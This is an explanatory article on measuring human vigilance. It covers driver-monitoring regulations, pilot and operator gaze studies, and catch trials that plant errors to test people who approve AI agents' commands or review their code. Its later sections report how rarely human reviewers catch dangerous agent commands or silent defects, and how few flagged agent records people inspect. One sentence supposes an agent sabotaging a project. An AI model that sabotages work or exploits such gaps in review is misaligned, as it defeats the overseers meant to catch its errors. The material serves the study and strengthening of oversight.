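PERCLOS, a common measure of drowsiness, is the share of time, usually over a minute or more, in which the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. Someone whose eyes are closed for 6 seconds in a minute scores 10 percent. A single 2-second closure adds only about 3 percentage points, but a car at 120 km/h travels 67 meters in that time, so systems also look for individual long closures. To decide which scores count as drowsy, developers often compare them with drivers' own ratings of how sleepy they feel, but these ratings are imprecise.

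### What European rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers ordinary driving. It has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. The table compares the two, using the original text of the UN regulation.

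| | EU distraction warning | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Ordinary driving from 20 km/h | Assisted driving, with the warnings below above 10 km/h |
| What counts as looking away | Looking well below the windshield | Looking anywhere irrelevant to driving, including the dashboard |
| First warning | After 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, or 6 seconds from 20 km/h | After 5 seconds |
| If the driver keeps looking away | Warning may intensify | Stronger warning by 8 seconds, instruction to take control by 13, start of a safe stop by 18 |
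| Can the driver switch it off? | Yes, until the next start | No, as the assistance may run only while it can monitor the driver |

The EU area is narrow. It lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and excludes the windshield, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). A driver who holds a phone near the top of the steering wheel may therefore get no warning. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) argues that systems that meet only this minimum are virtually useless, because people often hold or mount their phones at dashboard height. He works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for stricter rules.

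Mütze also objects to the time limits. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU limits also allow longer looks at lower speeds, so a car at 49 km/h can travel farther before the first warning (82 meters) than one at 50 km/h (49 meters).

Switching on driving assistance can also lengthen the time drivers may look away before they are warned. The EU warning may turn itself off while the assistance monitors the driver by its own method, so at highway speed the limit for looking at one's lap rises from 3.5 to 5 seconds. Yet this is when drivers are most tempted to look away. Mütze cites research by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers accustomed to assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as with it off. Part of that difference may arise because drivers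 switched it on when they wanted to do something else. But he also cites Reagan and colleagues, who found that the longer drivers used such systems, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

A time limit on single looks can also miss drivers who look away repeatedly. Under the UN regulation, looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again. If that were the whole rule, a driver could repeatedly look down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the time looking away without a warning. Manufacturers therefore have to deal with repeated short looks, but the regulation lets them decide how.

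The UN rules have since come to rely more on cameras. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes an amendment, since adopted, that lets cars skip requests to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that further amendments followed in June 2026. Norway's representative had welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the draft of these later amendments, but worried that hands-off driving and maneuvers started by the car would bring assistance too close to full automation. Such amendments normally take at least six months to enter into force.

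### Error rates and ratings

The EU approval test resembles a set of catch trials for the camera. A test driver looks at up to 14 places, such as each knee, the gear shifter and the passenger's footwell, at a lower and a higher speed. If no warning comes in time, the tester repeats the trial up to twice. A single place that the system misses all three times is enough to refuse approval.

This sounds strict, but a system has to miss the same place three times in a row to fail. If it misses a share $m$ of looks at random, and all 14 places lie in the monitored area, its chance of passing is

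$$(1-m^3)^{28}.$$

A system that misses 20 percent of looks would pass about 80 percent of the time. The test is better at finding blind spots, since a camera that can never detect a look at the left knee will miss it in all three trials. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard, so the test may not show how well the camera works on many real faces. Manufacturers must separately provide evidence from trials with a representative range of drivers.

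The rule requires manufacturers to minimize false alarms but sets no limit on them, and the approval test counts only misses. As with threat image projection, a system could pass by warning too readily. Annoyed drivers would later switch the warnings off.

Safety ratings press manufacturers to do more than the minimum. Euro NCAP's draft covers drowsiness and sudden illness as well as distraction, and distinguishes a sleeping driver from one who has stopped responding. It also describes cars whose safety systems react earlier when the driver is impaired, which could help even if the driver ignores the warning.

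In the United States, where the UN rules do not apply, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, rates the safeguards on partly automated cars. It looks for systems that check both the driver's gaze and hands and escalate their warnings quickly. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings compare the design of safeguards, so they don't show how many distracted drivers each camera detects.

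### Gaze in control rooms and cockpits

A driver usually needs to watch the road, but an operator in a control room or cockpit has to divide attention among many displays. A researcher can compare an eye tracker's record with the scan the job requires, such as checking every display at least once a minute.

The total number of looks is a poor basis for this comparison. Suppose a fault stays visible for 30 seconds and could start at any time in a ten-minute period. An operator who looks at the display once a minute has a 50 percent chance of looking while the fault is visible. An operator who looks ten times at 12-second intervals at the start of the period, then ignores the display, has an 18 percent chance. The longest gap between looks, or the share of time a display was overdue for a check, would show the difference.

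In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants supervised three automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. They looked about equally often at all three, although the least reliable one made many more errors. They were equally good at catching failures on each display, and did worse when their workload was higher. They seem to have judged the system as a whole rather than each display separately.

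They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A likely reason is that operators must find a missed problem unprompted, whereas a false alarm gives them something to check. Spreading their looks evenly evidently did not make up for this.

In *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found a similar gap among professionals. They tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during a one-hour flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the labels that show the autopilot's mode. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

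An airline could teach pilots to look at the mode labels more often and use eye tracking to check that they do. This would help with mode changes that pilots don't look at, but not with those they see and misunderstand. To detect a misunderstanding, an instructor would have to ask the pilot what the aircraft is about to do, or see whether the pilot intervenes.

### Brain waves and heart rate

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record brain activity, which can show signs of drowsiness, as it did in the German safety-pedal experiment. But those participants sat still with their eyes closed. At work, people blink, talk and move, and the electrical signals from their muscles and eyes can mask those from the brain. The electrodes must also stay in good contact with the scalp throughout a shift.

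Heart rate is easier to record, with a chest strap or a watch, but harder to interpret. It changes with exertion, heat, caffeine and stress as well as with mental effort. It also varies so much between people that a system has to be calibrated to each person's normal range.

Even a sensor that performed well at work would produce many false alarms if drowsiness were rare. Suppose an operator is drowsy 2 percent of the time, and a sensor flags 90 percent of drowsy minutes and 5 percent of alert ones. In 1,000 minutes, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. A laboratory study in which half the recordings come from sleepy people would not reveal this problem, because about 95 percent of the same sensor's alarms would then be correct.

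These measures are most useful for finding which shifts or tasks make people sleepy, because researchers can average over many hours and people. They are much less useful for telling whether someone is watching a machine. The Tempe operator was rested and awake, and a person absorbed in a television show could have much the same heart rate as a person concentrating on the road.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

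An operator's gaze shows at least what they had the chance to see. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested how much more it shows. In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

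Some drivers received reminders to supervise the car, and these reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some also received explicit instructions about the automation's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

A camera and a steering wheel sensor would both have classified these drivers as attentive until they crashed. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch in expectations. After half an hour in which the car had handled everything, the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

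De Waard and colleagues' highway simulator study left open whether the drivers who did nothing had missed the danger or had seen it and trusted the car to stop. Eye tracking on the test track also helps answer this, because it showed that some drivers do see the danger and trust the car to stop, and that this is common enough to matter.

The 28 percent figure may not apply directly to real roads. People on a test track may assume the experimenters would not let them get hurt, which would make them slower to intervene. A driver could also decide that a garbage bag was harmless to run over, which would be a risky judgment but not a failure to understand the situation. On the other hand, the drivers had only half an hour with the car, and someone who has supervised the same system for months without trouble may expect even more of it.

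Watching the eyes is still useful, because a driver looking at a phone has almost no chance of avoiding the obstacle. Suppose that 72 percent of drivers looking at the road respond in time, as on the test track, and that none of the others do. If warnings raise the share of drivers looking at the road from 70 to 98 percent (invented figures), the share who respond in time rises from 50 to 71 percent. Almost all the remaining failures are among drivers the camera classifies as attentive, so better cameras or stricter time limits would hardly reduce them.

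The introduction to UNECE's regulation states that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) makes this the main objection to hands-off driving, because the primary safeguard is then a check that the driver is looking ahead. The test-track results support that objection, but they also suggest that requiring hands on the wheel would not solve the problem, because the drivers who crashed had been holding it.

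An employer can test how well a gaze score predicts whether people will catch failures by planting some in a simulator while an eye tracker runs. If people with good gaze scores catch many more of the failures than people with bad scores, the score is a useful substitute for catch trials in daily work. If they look at the failures and still do not respond, the problem lies in the training or the design of the system, and more warnings about looking away will not fix it.

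### A recording that nobody watched

The camera in the Uber test car in Tempe did not sound a warning when the operator looked away, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so the camera was useful mainly to the crash investigators.

A live warning could have changed the outcome. The operator last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at about 70 km/h. Under the EU limit of 3.5 seconds, a warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before the impact, just enough time to stop on the dry road if she had reacted within about a second and braked hard. Under the UN limit of 5 seconds, it would have come about a second before the impact, when she looked up anyway.

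The warnings she would have received earlier in the trip matter more. During the 26.5-second look on the first loop, a car following the UN timings would have warned her three times and begun to stop by itself after at most 18 seconds. That would have interrupted the television show about 23 minutes before the crash, and a record of the stop would have given a supervisor a reason to call her in. The UN regulation covers driving assistance in production cars, not experimental vehicles like this one.

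Reviewing the video would have taken little work even without such software. The operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down, so about 17 of 50 still images taken at random moments would have shown her doing so. For an operator who glanced at the controls 5 percent of the time, the number would have been two or three. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and a supervisor could go through 50 images in a few minutes.

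Such reviews had recently become more important. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while General Motors' Cruise still used two. A second operator would probably have noticed the television show at once, but with nobody else in the car, the recording was the only regular evidence of where the operator looked.

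The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that the company's ineffective oversight of its operators contributed. To avoid the same mistake, an employer that installs cameras has to decide who reviews the footage, how much of each shift they sample, and what they do about problems. It should also check that the reviews take place, for example by counting how many trips a supervisor reviewed last month.

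The cameras that the EU requires in ordinary cars can alert a driver in the moment, but they must work without identifying the driver and may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function. An employer that wants to know how its drivers behave over months therefore needs a separate system, and has to justify the recording under data protection law.

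## Catch trials for people who review the work of AI systems

People who review the work of AI systems can read every line and still miss the error, much as some drivers on the test track looked at the obstacle and hit it. The job takes several forms. A programmer approves commands before an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) runs them, or checks the code it has written. A radiologist confirms or overrides a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A recruiter accepts or changes a recommended shortlist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this monitoring as a signal detection task, so hit rates and false alarm rates apply to it as they do to baggage screening.

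In a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their work (cited in Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

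Anthropic ran what amounts to a catch trial. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor's software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

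Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like a growing habit of approving requests, or like the vigilance decrement. But unless the vendor randomly chose when the dangerous command appeared, some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, because those who got through 50 requests before the trial may have been quick to approve from the start.

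Real users might do better than the testers because they have their own files to lose, or worse because nobody is evaluating them. A clearly dangerous command is easy to spot, so most of these misses probably came from not reading the request.

Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the new default in its product. In auto mode, a classifier (software that sorts commands into acceptable and risky) decides in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The company had an interest in this result. It also gave no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

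The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding reviewers like these as a second line of defense would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Some users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and a catch trial cannot measure the attention of someone who never sees a request. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which frequent requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, though not necessarily that they found an error, since they may have wanted a different plan.

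### Checking an agent's code

Reviewers who check the work can still miss its errors. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two more. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

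Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

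Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test. In 40 cases they checked something specific to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects by other routes. Most misses therefore came from checks that were too general or from misreading the results, and only a few from doing no checks beyond the required test.

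This makes catch trials in code review harder to score. A programmer who misses a silent defect may have worked hard on the wrong test, unlike a screener who misses an obvious gun, and telling that programmer to pay more attention would not help much. Skill also mattered. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people.

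Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether a review succeeded than eye tracking or heart rate, neither of which was reliable. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28 percent in the first. Practice could explain part of this improvement, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the results. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Planted errors with feedback may improve reviewing by prompting more thorough checks, but a person who expects a trap is no longer reviewing as they normally would.

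A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is suggestive at best.

### When a score measures willingness to accept

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. Fifty-five students used it for a programming exercise without knowing that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. A student who accepted the line unchanged failed the check.

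Students who accepted suggestions with the Tab key more often tended to fail more checks (correlation 0.73). This is partly because of the scoring, since a student who accepts every suggestion fails every check and one who accepts none passes them all, even if neither reads the suggestions. Failing checks correlated only weakly (−0.17) with how well the finished program worked.

This is another form of the response criterion problem, so researchers should also report how often students accept correct suggestions. The same applies to people who approve an agent's commands.

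### Items with known answers in labeling and moderation

Companies that pay people to label data or moderate online posts can use a simpler kind of catch trial. They mix gold-standard items, whose correct answers experts have already agreed on, into the ordinary queue. A worker's answer to such an item need not affect anything outside the test, so the company can run these trials cheaply and often.

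American clinical laboratories face a similar test. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), they must process real patients' samples alongside samples whose known results are withheld from them.

A few gold-standard items are enough to expose someone who answers at random. Suppose each item has four possible labels, a careful worker gets 90 percent right, and the company requires at least 7 correct answers out of 10. A worker who guesses every time has about a 0.4 percent chance of passing, while the careful worker has about a 1 percent chance of failing.

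Someone who is careless only some of the time is harder to detect. A worker who labels half the items carefully and guesses the rest would get about 58 percent right on average and pass the same test about 32 percent of the time. With 50 items and the same 70 percent standard, the chance of passing falls to about 5 percent.

If 95 percent of the gold-standard posts are harmless, a moderator who approves everything scores 95 percent. The company should therefore include enough rule-breaking posts and report the hit rate and false alarm rate separately.

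Gold-standard items have two weaknesses as a measure of skill. Workers may learn to recognize them if the company reuses a small set. Experts also agree most readily on clear cases, so the items are better at detecting workers who don't read the posts than workers who misjudge difficult ones.

### How long it takes to test one reviewer

If a reviewer sees 100 items a day and the employer plants errors in 2 percent of them, the reviewer gets two catch trials a day. By the formula given earlier, the reviewer would have to catch 59 planted errors without a miss to put an upper limit of 5 percent on the miss rate. That would take about 30 working days, or six weeks.

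Even a very good reviewer, who misses only 2 percent of planted errors, has about a 30 percent chance of catching 59 in a row. After one miss, the employer would need 93 trials in total to support the same limit on the miss rate, which would take 47 working days.

Finding a poor reviewer is much faster. Someone who catches 39 percent of planted errors, the average in the coding study, has about a 1 percent chance of catching all of the first five. At two planted errors a day, that test takes less than three days.

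Suppose the vendor updates the AI model after 20 working days. The reviewer has caught all 40 planted errors by then, and catches another 20 by day 30. If the new model makes different kinds of mistakes, and the employer has changed the planted errors to match, only the last 20 trials test the reviewer on the current job. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 14 percent, instead of the 5 percent that all 60 trials would give. Reaching 59 trials with the new errors would take another 20 days.

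The table shows how the result depends on the share of planted errors if the vendor updates the model every 20 working days.

| Share of items with planted errors | Catch trials per day | Working days for 59 trials | Upper limit on miss rate after 20 days with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 59 | 14% |
| 2% | 2 | 30 | 7% |
| 3% | 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 5% | 5 | 12 | 3% |

At 2 percent, the employer would never collect 59 trials from one reviewer on one version of the model. Pooling results from ten reviewers would produce 59 trials in three days, but they would measure the team's average performance, not any one reviewer's.

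The earlier trials still have some value, because a reviewer who was paying attention last week is probably paying attention this week. But an employer who keeps planting the old errors may not notice that the test has become outdated. Suppose 30 percent of the new model's mistakes are of kinds missing from the old set, and the reviewer catches 95 percent of the familiar kinds but only half of the new ones. The test score would stay at 95 percent while the share of real mistakes caught fell to about 82 percent.

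An update that makes the model more accurate also changes what the test measures. If a reviewer checks about 100 items a day and the AI is wrong in 1 percent of ordinary items, the reviewer sees about one real error a day and two planted ones. If the update cuts the AI's error rate to 0.1 percent, about 95 percent of the errors the reviewer sees are planted. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so the score may then overstate how well the reviewer would do without the planted errors.

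Catch trials would yield even less data on staff who monitor agents inside an AI company. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. Planting errors in 2 percent of those 50 would give one catch trial a week for the whole team, so collecting 59 would take more than a year.

### Making realistic errors

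In the coding study, participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest, a difference the researchers had not seen in their pilot. An employer should therefore measure how hard each planted error is before using it to compare reviewers, as airports can do with threat images.

Omissions are an especially easy kind of error to leave out of a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. The seven that every tool missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. People may differ from AI tools in this respect, but catch trials that contain only wrong statements cannot test whether a reviewer notices missing information.

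In long tasks, errors can also begin many steps before the final answer. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents and found that the original fault typically entered about 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. (These figures are approximate because an AI model did the classification.) A tester who changes only the final answer creates a different kind of error, because the earlier steps still support the correct answer. Reviewers could learn to spot planted errors by that mismatch. A more realistic trial would plant the fault early in a copy of the work and let the agent continue from there.

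Real mistakes are a good source of test material. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record defects in AI-generated work, whether a person had reviewed the work, and whether the defect was found during the review or later. The defects that reviewers missed would be the most useful for testing, because those caught during review would tend to make the test too easy.

### Errors with no agreed answer

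Some work has no answer that every competent reviewer would accept. Two recruiters may reasonably rank the same applicants differently, and two radiologists may disagree about a faint shadow. If a reviewer accepts a recommendation that the tester considers wrong, the reviewer may have been careless or may disagree with the tester.

Testers can reduce this problem by planting errors of fact. For example, a recommendation that lists a qualification missing from the application is wrong whatever the recruiter thinks of the applicant. For medical images, testers can use cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis, or ask several specialists to judge each case independently and keep only those on which they agree, though this again favors clear cases. A high score on such trials shows that the reviewer checks the facts, but is weaker evidence about the reviewer's judgment.

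Disputed cases can still be useful if nobody scores the answers as right or wrong. An organization could give the same case to several reviewers and look at how much they disagree and why. Wide disagreement may mean that the organization has not decided when a reviewer should override the AI. In their template for documenting oversight, Gaube and colleagues ask organizations to write down such decision rules.

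### Keeping a planted action from being carried out

A planted command could delete real files if the reviewer approved it. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text that the testers saw, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous. In real work, the fake text would also hide the agent's real request, so the software would have to show that request afterwards and ask for a new decision.

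Planted flaws are harder to contain in code. In Hutchison and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions became part of a student's program if the student accepted them, which did little harm in a class exercise. In a company, a planted security flaw could reach customers, or other programmers and agents could build on it, before anyone removed it. An automatic block that doesn't depend on the reviewer should therefore prevent the release of such code. The tester also needs to record every planted flaw and check that each one has been removed.

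A hospital could test doctors with a false recommendation about an invented patient, or about a past case that the system does not link to anyone receiving care. If the tester instead changes the recommendation for a current patient, the system must reveal the change as soon as the doctor responds and before anyone acts on the false advice. Otherwise, a doctor who rightly rejects the advice might lose time looking for an error in the patient's record.

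Correct responses can also be disruptive. A reviewer who believes that an agent is sabotaging a project may shut the agent down, call colleagues and start an investigation. The tester has to be ready to step in when this happens, as in the control-room tests discussed earlier.

### Failures that no library contains

A set of planted errors can only contain kinds of failure that someone has thought of, and each new AI model may fail in unfamiliar ways.

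Employers can get some evidence about unforeseen errors by having two people review the same real work independently. Suppose that one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 of the same ones. The first reviewer caught 10 of the 15 errors that the second found, which suggests a hit rate of 67 percent. If the two reviewers' chances of finding an error are independent, the estimated total is

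$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30,$$

so together they found 25 of about 30 errors.

This method needs no planted errors, and it works for kinds of failure that nobody expected, as long as at least one reviewer recognizes them. But both reviewers tend to find the easy errors, so the method overestimates their hit rates and underestimates how many errors remain.

### Proposals that nobody has tried

The experiments with permission requests, silent defects and code suggestions all took place in settings arranged for research or teaching. Several proposals would extend such tests to everyday work.

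Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, want a government standard under which AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. They also propose planting flawed recommendations from AI agents about major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and counting how often people override them. They note that companies have begun to test their automated monitors with planted flaws, but nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They expect such tests to overstate how often people catch real flaws, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

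A combined score, like the result of a covert test at an airport, would measure the whole process. Suppose monitors flag 90 percent of planted flaws, half of those flags reach a reviewer, and reviewers recognize 60 percent of the flaws they see. The company catches 27 percent overall, and someone who saw only that figure might blame the reviewers for flaws that never reached them. To measure the reviewers separately, the company would have to put planted cases directly into their queue.

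Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. Reviewers who miss them would be given a break, a different task or retraining. The position paper does not test this proposal. A single miss is weak evidence about one person, so it justifies a break better than compulsory retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who try to raise their scores may also concentrate on finding canaries and neglect other errors.

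Forced-review sampling regularly sends a person some items that the system would otherwise have handled alone. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) include it in a design for submarine software that would hide low-value security alerts when the crew is busy. They want the samples to keep operators from approving everything by habit. The design is untried, and they describe as a hypothesis its central claim that conditions aboard can predict how well people review.

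Forced review makes people look at more items, but it does not measure whether they notice errors, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. An employer could measure this by planting errors in some of the samples or having a second person check them. Conklin and colleagues also expect the samples to help in the same way as varying the automation's reliability. That benefit may not apply to forced review, because the 1993 complacency experiment varied the automation's failure rate, while forced review changes only how often a person has to look.

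### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Automation bias is one of the main problems that catch trials measure.

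The duty does not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

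Article 14 does not set a minimum hit rate for overseers or require anyone to test them. A technical standard could add such a test, and the standard Pistillo and colleagues propose for the United States would do so for AI companies. The rules for American airports and clinical laboratories already require tests with known answers. For now, a company that wants to show that its overseers stay alert to automation bias will have to design its own test, and the permission-request study is a reason not to assume they would pass.
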